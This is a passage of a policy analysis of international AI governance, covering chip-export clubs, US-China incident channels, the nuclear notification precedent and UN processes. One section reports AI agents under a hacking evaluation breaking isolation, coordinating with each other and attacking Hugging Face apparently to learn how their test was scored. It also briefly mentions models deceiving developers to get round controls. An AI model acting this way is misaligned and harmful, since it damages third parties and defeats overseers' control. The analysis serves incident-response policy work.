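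Even with published conditions, China might refuse. It would have to let foreigners verify that it complies with standards it did not write, in exchange for chips that its rivals could withhold again. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, partly because China objects to the export controls and the United States fears espionage.

Some criticism also comes from within the club's membership. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, an article from the French outlet Mediapart, attacks the EU's decision to join as vassalage that contradicts its talk of digital sovereignty. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission says it expects better coordination among allies and new opportunities for European business. Both could be right, because European companies may get more reliable supplies now while their governments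 become less able to resist an American demand later.

### Whether a coalition of democracies would be legitimate

Ryan objects to who makes the rules in Amodei's plan. A biological weapon designed with the help of AI would threaten people regardless of their government's alliances, and a system that escaped human control would not stop at the coalition's borders. Many developing countries are especially exposed because their hospitals and computer networks could not cope with a major attack. Yet Amodei's essay mentions them only once, as possible recipients of benefits the coalition might choose to share.

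Ryan argues that this exclusion would make the coalition less effective as well as less fair. Its inspectors could see only what happened in member states, and governments that had no part in writing the rules would be less willing to follow them. Democracies would also damage their claim to legitimacy, which rests on giving people a say in decisions that affect them. Ryan contrasts the coalition with the nuclear treaty and inspection system, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

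One reply is that many of the developers that need oversight are in the United States, so a coalition could examine them without China's permission. Everyone would benefit if it did so properly. It could also start earlier, since a few governments can agree on rules faster than 193 can. This reply answers only part of the objection, because it does not address Chinese developers. It also assumes the coalition would regulate its own companies as firmly as it restricted its adversaries.

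Another reply is that rivals may never accept effective inspections. Ryan considers this the serious counter-argument and cites biological weapons. Governments spent a decade negotiating how to verify the ban on them, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that work on verification should start early because it is difficult. That is sound advice for technical research, but a government that needs to control dangerous exports next year cannot wait for the results.

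The nuclear precedent is also less favourable to Ryan than he suggests, because a regime can have broad membership and still be unfair. The Non-Proliferation Treaty brought in most of the world, but it did so by dividing states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not, and many governments still resent this. Belfield expects similar complaints about any agreement on chips.

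Ryan accepts coordination among democracies as a starting point, but he also wants a UN process on verifying frontier AI, a central role for the countries most at risk in setting standards, and a body beyond any single coalition that can certify or restrict the most dangerous systems. A coalition could partly meet these demands by publishing its entry conditions and letting non-members comment on the standards. It could also offer chips to any state that meets the conditions, democratic or not, but its members would then have less discretion over whom to trust.

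## Responding to a serious AI incident across borders

Incident response is the hardest job in the decentralised regime because governments cannot choose their partners, as they can in a club, and have no time to negotiate conditions. If an AI system attacked computer networks in several countries, the government best placed to stop it might be a rival. Officials have to act within hours or days, often on information that a company or another government would prefer to keep secret.

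The job has six steps:

1. Detect that something has gone wrong.
2. Notify the governments concerned.
3. Establish the facts, including which system was responsible.
4. Contain the damage.
5. Warn others who may be exposed.
6. Draw rules from the incident.

The steps can overlap. A company may have to shut a system down before anyone knows what caused the incident, and a warning delayed until all the facts are known may come too late. Lawfare argued, in support of a hotline between the United States and China, that governments need both prevention and a way to contain the incidents they fail to prevent.

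### What the OECD records

The OECD has done much of the international groundwork. In May 2024 it published a definition of an AI incident that governments could share. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates human rights or other legal rights, or damages property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

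The second definition is important for advanced AI. If a model gets out of a test environment and its developer stops it before it does any damage, the OECD would count this as a hazard, not an incident, but other developers could learn as much from it as from an accident.

The OECD also runs a public monitor that collects news reports of incidents and hazards and sorts them automatically. It helps show which kinds of harm are becoming more common. But it only includes events that the press has reported, so it cannot give governments early warning of something a company has kept quiet.

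In February 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework, which lists 29 items of information about an incident, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it. Regulators in countries that adopt the framework can compare their cases. They could also use it as a template for urgent messages, although the OECD designed it for keeping records. Neither the framework nor the OECD's incident monitor requires companies or governments to report anything, and neither provides a 24-hour contact point for officials.

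### Whom the law tells first

The EU, California and New York require frontier developers to report incidents. Under the EU's code of practice, a company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Companies report to the AI Office in the EU and to the state's Office of Emergency Services in California.

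A company owes these duties to its regulator. They do not require the regulator to tell a foreign government, so a country without such a law depends on the company, or on the goodwill of a country that has one, to learn of an incident.

The definitions also leave gaps. California's mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it could exclude a break-in that hurt nobody, though it does include some cases where a model deceives its own developer to get round controls. In the EU, the duties are less clear for a system that a company is still testing than for a model already on sale.

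### The attack on Hugging Face, step by step

Such a break-in occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets for users around the world. OpenAI, the independent testing organisation METR and the AI safety research group Redwood published reports on it on 26 August.

The table follows the incident through the six steps.

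| Step | What happened | International body with a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out | None; the OECD's monitor relies on news reports |
| Notify | Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July | None with a duty to alert governments |
| Establish the facts | OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their findings | None; the network of AI institutes has the skills but no power to investigate |
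| Contain | OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them | None; only companies and national authorities can act |
| Warn others | The public disclosure and the later reports served as warnings | The UN keeps a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, but governments need not use it |
| Draw rules | OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and a US senator opened an inquiry | The OECD, the G7 and the network can write voluntary guidance |

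No international body had a duty to act at any of the first four steps. The companies dealt with the attack, and two outside organisations helped explain it. This worked fairly well because OpenAI could identify its own agents and had reason to stop them. If a developer had denied responsibility or lost the ability to stop its system, governments would have had much less information to act on.

A week passed between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably behind it. During that week the American government could not have sent a useful warning over any hotline, because even OpenAI did not know there was anything to warn about. A faster channel between governments saves time only after somebody has recognised the incident. Developers therefore have to monitor their own tests closely, and regulators have to make sure that they do.

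The events of the same week are also the best argument for having a channel. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese officials would have seen an attack from American computers and might well have suspected the American government. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Nobody looking only at the damaged network would have guessed this, and a quick explanation could have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding.

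METR's findings also mattered to other developers. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Any company that tests agents in large groups could check its own set-up for the same weakness. But the report came out more than five weeks after OpenAI identified the agents. A careful investigation can reasonably take that long, but other developers need a warning much sooner, so governments need a way to send a short alert first and the explanation later.

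International bodies could still have taken up the last step. G20 ministers had an early opportunity when they met at Chapel Hill a week after the reports appeared, but they did not ask developers to report serious incidents in the texts they agreed there.

### The Medicare delay

The delay was longer in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access occurred in June 2026. The company learned of it in August, but the Australian government did not hear of it until 10 September, at least ten weeks after it happened.

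That period consists of two delays. The first, from June to August, was a failure of detection, which a notification rule would not have shortened. The second lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August the company found out. With a 15-day deadline, Australia would have been told sooner only if the company had known before 26 August. New York's 72-hour limit would have led to earlier notice whatever the date of discovery, if it had been in force, applied to this incident and required the company to tell Australia.

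Australia belongs to the OECD, the G20, the network of AI institutes and Pax Silica, but none of these memberships gave it a right to an earlier warning. A government in its position can wait for an international agreement or make prompt notification a legal condition of doing business in the country. A national law would be quicker to adopt but harder to enforce against a company with no staff or customers there.

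Delays like these are the clearest sign that a government is failing at notification. Officials can watch for them by recording when each incident began, when the company discovered it and when the affected government heard about it. If ministers regularly learn of incidents from newspapers, the arrangement is not working, even if many forums discuss it.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

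The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed to set up a channel for serious AI incidents. No other channel between governments meant specifically for such incidents includes both countries. Their trade negotiators prepared it in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026, and the White House announced it on 25 September, at the end of President Xi's state visit. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Xinhua confirmed both from the Chinese side the next day in *Urgent* (2026).

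The two governments describe the arrangement a little differently. The White House stated that both leaders agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept the older term. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, counts an exchange during the September talks as the first session. The American administration planned the inaugural talks for November, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, although the White House's phrase "the next exchange" fits the Chinese account better. These differences do little harm by themselves, but they suggest that officials should not assume the other side understands a word such as "incident" the same way.

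Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an incident in its fact sheet. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has also mentioned two subjects for the talks: autonomous agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These are sensible subjects, but an official on duty needs a more exact test of when to send an alert.

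The attack on Hugging Face would be a difficult case under the American proposal. American agents attacked an American company, and officials in Washington might have decided this did not threaten national security. But Chinese developers also publish models on Hugging Face, so they had an interest in knowing quickly what had happened. A threshold based only on the sender's security would exclude incidents that matter to the receiver.

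Nor had the governments stated publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They would need to settle at least these points before anyone could rely on it:

- what kinds of incident call for an alert, and whether near misses count
- who sends and receives alerts, and whether those people can judge technical evidence
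- how soon the first message must go out, and what it must contain
- whether the receiving government may pass the warning to companies and other countries.

On 16 November the emergency mechanism was still not operating, according to Reuters sources cited by VOA. The two sides had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. This can work when the officials know each other and can be reached, but it is a poor substitute for a staffed channel because a minister's office may not recognise a technical warning as urgent.

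### What the Shenzhen meeting decided

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA reported that they would also use the talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems.

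Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. On AI, it includes only Xi's general wishes, mentioned earlier, and does not mention any decision on the incident channel or on sharing test methods.

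The American side had not yet published its own account of the meeting when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared soon afterward. Trump told reporters that he and Xi both saw at least minimal safety measures as a good thing. Asked what those measures would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

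The only result Bessent announced concerns the unwritten understanding on military AI described earlier. His wording leaves its scope uncertain. In the CNBC interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first spoke of involving humans in "any military decisions" and then of not starting a "major military operation" without one. The first would cover a drone's choice of target, but the second might not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that experts still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Such scenarios would also help officials decide which errors deserve an alert.

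None of these accounts reports a decision in Shenzhen on warnings or shared testing methods. Officials may have made progress in private, since a channel can work without a communiqué. But developers cannot prepare to use a channel whose rules they have not seen, and other governments cannot tell whether they would hear of a warning. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. They could announce the missing details there.

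### Lessons from earlier hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. In 1983 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called the link "invaluable in major crises".

The American experience with China is less encouraging. In April 1998 the two countries announced a secure telephone link between their presidents. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by logogram, recounts that calls on this hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after American and Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left a separate defence telephone link unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon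 in 2023.

That defence link also requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, and an AI agent could do a great deal in that time. The people at either end of the existing lines lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means. An AI channel could solve both problems by keeping technical staff on duty and using a short standard message that can be sent without notice.

It is harder to protect the channel from politics. The channel came out of the economic and trade talks, and the chief negotiators in those talks, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, also lead the AI dialogue. Their access to their presidents and their working relationship help, but they are also arguing over chips, tariffs and minerals. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and China threatened countermeasures against the latest American chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Either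 government might be tempted to suspend the AI talks to show displeasure about something else.

Suspicion could also affect how each side interprets the other's warnings. On 20 November Bessent called the American developers' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official who received an alert about such a model would have to decide whether Washington was reporting a danger or making an accusation. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing that alerts will describe what has happened without assigning blame.

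*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends a standing dialogue that draws on the two countries' consultations about military safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren find that such talks have lasted when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. The present arrangement best meets the last condition, because neither government wants to mistake a runaway AI agent for an act of war. It meets the other two less well, because the meetings depend on the leaders' timetable and the subject, "risks and benefits", is very broad.

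In September the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two projects need to be linked carefully, because a warning sent first on the wrong line could be delayed by hours. A military line suits an incident involving weapons, but civilian developers and health ministries would need another route.

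### What the nuclear convention does differently

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a useful working model for reporting AI incidents across borders. An explosion destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on 28 April, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident only that evening. States adopted the convention five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later. The United States, China and Russia are all parties.

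A state where such an accident happens must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It then supplies further facts as they become known, such as the probable cause, radiation measurements and the weather. The IAEA passes the information on to its members and to other states at risk.

| Feature | Nuclear convention | US–China AI channel, as published |
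|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actual or likely release that may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety | No definition |
| Duty | Binding in international law | Agreement to set up a channel |
| Who hears | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | The other government |
| First message | Time, place and nature of the accident | Not specified |
| Contact points | Named by each state, with the IAEA reachable at all hours | Not specified |

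AI negotiators could most usefully borrow the nuclear text's trigger for reporting. It depends on the danger to other countries, so a government doesn't have to report every fault at home. An AI version might cover any incident in which a system has caused, or probably will cause, serious harm abroad. Negotiators would still have to decide what counts as serious, which the nuclear text also leaves partly to judgement.

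The convention's binding duty to report accidents makes silence more embarrassing, but states can still conceal them. The convention has no inspectors to find concealed accidents, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. In 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected a radioactive isotope, ruthenium-106. Scientists traced the likely source to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no state ever reported an accident.

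Notification is harder for AI than for nuclear power. Neighbouring countries with the right instruments can measure fallout that drifts across their borders, but they may see no trace of a stolen model or a compromised network. Governments also license nuclear reactors and know where they are, whereas an AI incident may begin inside a company that has told no one. Any state that promised to notify others would first have to require its own developers to notify the government, as the EU and a few American states have begun to do.

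A warning may also help the next attacker if it reveals how an attack worked before other companies have repaired the same weakness. The nuclear convention lets a state supply information in confidence, and an AI agreement would need a stronger version of that rule. The first message could name the kinds of system at risk and what to switch off, while the technical details would go only to people who need them to make repairs.

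### Two powers or many

A channel between the United States and China has the speed and candour of other small groups. Most frontier developers are based in one of these two countries, so their governments will often be able to order the responsible company to act. The channel also links the two states between which a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

But many of those harmed will live outside the United States and China. If an American AI agent damaged hospitals in Kenya, Washington would use the channel to tell Beijing, but Kenya's government would have no right to be told. The two powers might even prefer to keep an embarrassing incident secret. A wider arrangement would give affected countries a right to the warning and would include governments that may notice the harm first.

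Washington and Beijing disagree about widening their bilateral talks on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. The Chinese foreign ministry supports the bilateral talks but wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. A wider system also has no obvious host. The OECD has staff and shared definitions, but China is not a member. The UN includes every state but has no team that assesses AI incidents, and the AI institutes have the technical skill but leave out most of the world.

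Some researchers would go further and create an institution whose duties begin when models reach certain capability thresholds, but states can start notifying each other without one. The nuclear convention lets a state warn its neighbours directly, and the United States and China could each promise to do the same whenever an incident affects a third country, without accepting an international regulator. Governments could find whom to call in the UN's directory of cyber contacts. A first trial might be a test message, sent without notice on a weekend, to see how long each government takes to answer.

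## Including the countries outside the clubs

Most countries with no right to an incident warning from the United States or China also have no vote on the principles, tests and export rules that smaller groups of states agree on. Their governments can fairly complain about that. Leaving them out can also make the rules less effective, though how much depends on the country.

### Why exclusion affects results

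Some excluded states host AI developers. China is by far the most important, but the United Arab Emirates also has the Falcon family of models, which it promoted at a UN summit in November 2026, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). The Emirates belong to neither the OECD nor the G20, so a developer there could ignore both bodies' principles without embarrassing its government.

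Other outsiders supply essential parts. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but it is not a member of the OECD, the G20 or the UN. Even a rule that all 193 UN members accepted would not cover Taiwan's chip production without a separate arrangement with Taiwan. Governments can also reject standards they did not help write or, as China has done, found their own body.

Weak defences in one country could also endanger others, because an AI agent that escaped control could use poorly monitored networks there to launch attacks abroad. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cites in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

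The reasons for including a country vary. An agreement without China would leave out several leading developers. Barbados has none, and the case for including it is mainly that its people would suffer some of the harm from advanced AI. States with developers or chips have to accept limits, while most others need warnings, test results and specialists who can judge them.

### Who is left out

The OECD has 38 member countries and the G20 includes eight more countries, for a total of 46. The other 147 UN members have no national seat in either body. The EU represents five of them in the G20 and the African Union represents 53, which leaves 89 with no representation in either body.

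The table gives some examples from outside the OECD.

| Country | G20 | Global Partnership on AI | Network of AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Own seat | No | No |
| India | Own seat | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | Own seat | No | No |
| Kenya | Through the African Union | No | Yes |
| Singapore | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | No | No | No |
| Barbados | No | No | No |

G20 membership doesn't guarantee influence elsewhere. Singapore isn't a member, but it has done far more to shape testing methods than India or Indonesia, both members.

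### The UN's scientific panel

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended measures including an international scientific panel, a global dialogue among governments and a fund for poorer countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the whole plan in *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, but the fund still has no money.

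The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 12 February 2026 for three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity, and their main task is to synthesise existing research in an annual report, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

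The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments to the UN's scientific panel on AI and objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate. It lost by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Only Paraguay voted with it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. In the OECD, an American objection would have blocked the decision. The General Assembly could appoint the panel anyway, but a majority vote cannot make American developers cooperate with it.

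The panel has worked quickly for a UN body, completing a preliminary report in three months and publishing it a week before governments met in Geneva in July. The panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). On 21 September it released a brief on safety and the loss of human control, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports. It held its second meeting in Barbados in November.

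A ministry with no AI specialists can use these reports to question a supplier's claims without relying on a foreign government's summary. But the panel reviews research and does not test models itself. Much of the evidence on the newest models is confidential, so the panel needs frontier developers and safety institutes to engage with it, as Guterres has encouraged them to do. If later reports contain nothing about those models beyond what their developers have published, the panel is not getting the access it needs.

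### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Global Dialogue gives every UN member an equal seat. About 1,500 delegates attended its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, which ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired. The delegates had two days for four broad themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, gaps in capacity between countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight.

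Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined discussions on AI governance, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. He must have meant a narrower set of talks, because all 193 members of UNESCO supported its AI Recommendation in 2021. Even so, the Dialogue reached governments that the OECD and the clubs had not.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance produced little that a government could act on. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants called for an inclusive system of governance, narrower digital divides and a move from abstract ethics to practical measures. A first meeting of this size may not have been able to do more. WAM's *Omar Sultan Al Olama participates in UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that more than 500 of the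 written submissions had asked for the process to continue, and that the second session is due in New York in 2027. If that session also ends in general appeals, the Dialogue will have given governments equal seats without deciding anything.

The consultations before Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions. EIN Presswire reports that governments were the only group in them to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most governments may therefore not share the priorities of people who want a universal forum because they worry about advanced AI. Capacity-building and safety overlap in testing, since a country that can evaluate models in its own languages gains both skills and protection.

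### Seats, adherence and summits

The African Union's seat in the G20 gives its 55 member states a say in texts that need consensus. They have to agree on a common position first, which is hard for countries as different as Egypt, Kenya and Chad. South Africa is the only African country with its own seat, but the American hosts have excluded it, so the Union is the only African member that can take part this year.

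States outside the OECD can adhere to its AI Recommendation. Nine have done so, not counting the EU, and Egypt appears to be the only one in Africa. Adherence requires little of a state and opens the way to the Hiroshima reporting framework and the Global Partnership on AI, but it does not give the state a vote on the text.

The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in 2023, where the United States and China signed the declaration, and continued in Seoul and Paris. In Paris in February 2025, 61 states, including China and India, agreed to make open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI a priority. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, according to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. These two governments' institutes have the best access to unreleased models.

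India hosted the summit in February 2026, the first in the series held outside the richer countries. The summits have the same weakness as the G20, since each host sets the theme and no permanent staff carry the work from one summit to the next.

### China's organisation and BRICS

Twenty-nine countries, apparently including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that aims to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

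President Xi Jinping described WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, and proposed to work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Governments ranked this kind of help first before Geneva. But China is offering the places, and WAICO has yet to show what it can provide itself.

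The accounts of the signing don't explain how members will vote, who will pay or when the agreement takes effect. These details will determine whether the smaller members have real influence. If China provides the headquarters, most of the budget and the senior staff, the smaller members may have no more control over WAICO than they have over American export policy.

Several states have ties to both camps. Kazakhstan entered Pax Silica in June, and its president praised WAICO in Shanghai a month later. Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement while it was negotiating to join the OECD. Such countries benefit from rival bodies because each has a reason to offer them something, and the arrangement becomes dangerous for them only if one side demands that they leave the other.

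BRICS is a looser group whose members include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, its leaders adopted a statement on AI governance that gave the UN the central role. BRICS has no secretariat to carry out the statement, and its members do not act as a bloc. Two of them, India and the United Arab Emirates, have signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration. The statement is useful mainly as a record of what these governments could agree on, such as national sovereignty and access to technology.

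### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, tried a different approach on 21 September 2026, when they published an appeal during the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories. Two are from Finland and one is the president of the European Commission, so the signatories represent 20 countries. Thirteen of these are OECD members, and the others are Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

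The signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

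The first request is weak because it is addressed to companies, while only a legislature or regulator can make a test mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to pass such laws at home. The third request commits nobody to creating an institution. The leaders also specified no thresholds and set up no testing regime (Hindustan Times, 2026). Establishing that a model had crossed a threshold would require access that developers now grant mostly to American and British testers.

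The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan did not sign at launch. By late November, Gill put the total at 32 states and the European Commission. The HeadTopics report of his count does not name the newcomers, so it is unclear whether Britain or France has joined. Gill did not claim the support of the United States or China. Without their support, an institution could set standards but could not verify what most frontier developers do.

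Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the leaders chose the wrong remedy. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he warns that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. This would be faster but would leave countries without such laws dependent on prosecutors in Brussels and Washington.

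A second appeal, the Paris Call, brought in some of the developers. President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered governments and companies for it on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the early signatories, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

The signatories agreed to build a common evaluation framework, drawing on the network of AI institutes, and to put non-sensitive results in a public repository. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers also promised to provide ways to shut their systems down. The repository could be the most useful part for countries outside the network, because they could read test results without negotiating for access. The French government has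 announced no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

### Guterres's proposal for a common framework

Two weeks later, on 23 November, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked member states to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as saying at the closing press conference that the hosts were calling on states to "begin discussions" on a framework, a lower target that governments could meet without producing one.

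The framework would include coordinated testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of frontier models and cross-border reports of serious incidents. Gill describes it as a structure on which countries could build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or regulation. Guterres wants national approaches that fit together, with comparable assessments and common terms, rather than one model for every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). This modest design makes agreement more likely, but oversight would depend on what each government chose to build.

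Poorer countries would need money to take part. Guterres hopes for initial pledges of about $3 billion for a capacity-building fund, but the hosts' declaration named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. An existing UN-supported network of 27 centres in five regions could train evaluators. Without the fund, many governments might adopt the framework but have nobody who could carry out a test.

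The proposal also lacks a powerful sponsor. The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He said he would advise his successor, whom member states had not yet chosen, to make the framework a priority, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. It should be clear by spring 2027 whether anyone has taken up the framework, because a text due in November would need a negotiating group and a chair by then.

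### Everyone or a few

People who favour universal membership argue that it would make the rules more legitimate and extend them to more countries. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Those who prefer small groups answer that a few governments can agree faster and accept stricter duties.

The American government appears to object more to the UN as a forum than to discussing the dangers of AI. It calls the UN panel an overreach, but it has agreed to discuss some of the same dangers with China alone. Bilateral talks let it protect its companies' secrets and avoid giving votes on American technology to states that have no frontier developers.

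China publicly argues the opposite. In Shanghai, Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others, presumably referring to American export controls. He also wanted AI to remain under human control, which is close to Stubb and Støre's main demand. Yet China did not join their appeal at its launch. It may dislike the prospect of verification, or prefer the organisation it founded.

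India's main concern in AI governance is access. Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who chaired the Paris summit with Macron, argued there that governance must also make AI available to the Global South, where computing power, skills and data are scarcest. India has since taken part in the work of both large and small groups, from BRICS to Pax Silica. It has reason to want wider membership in groups that distribute AI's benefits, and a place for itself in any club that controls chips.

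African governments hold different positions. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy gives priority to development, while the presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control. Language matters to both development and control. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN panel, said at Bridgetown that models perform worse in many African languages and may be less safe in them, according to UA.News. Only tests in those languages will reveal the problem, and no African institute has yet run a model in the network's joint exercises.

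The evidence doesn't clearly favor small groups or large ones. Pax Silica grew quickly but requires little of its members, and the network of AI institutes has been slow to test new models. Small groups act quickly and require a lot of their members only when those members want the same thing. Large groups can also act quickly when the danger is obvious, as states did when they adopted the nuclear notification convention after Chernobyl. But there has not yet been an AI accident that every government interprets in the same way.

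Membership can therefore vary with the task, as Klein and Patrick propose. Every country can use scientific assessments and incident warnings, and sharing them with one more country takes almost no extra effort. Limits on training or releasing dangerous models depend first on the few states that host the developers. The weakness of this division is that those states have little reason to accept limits that only other countries want.

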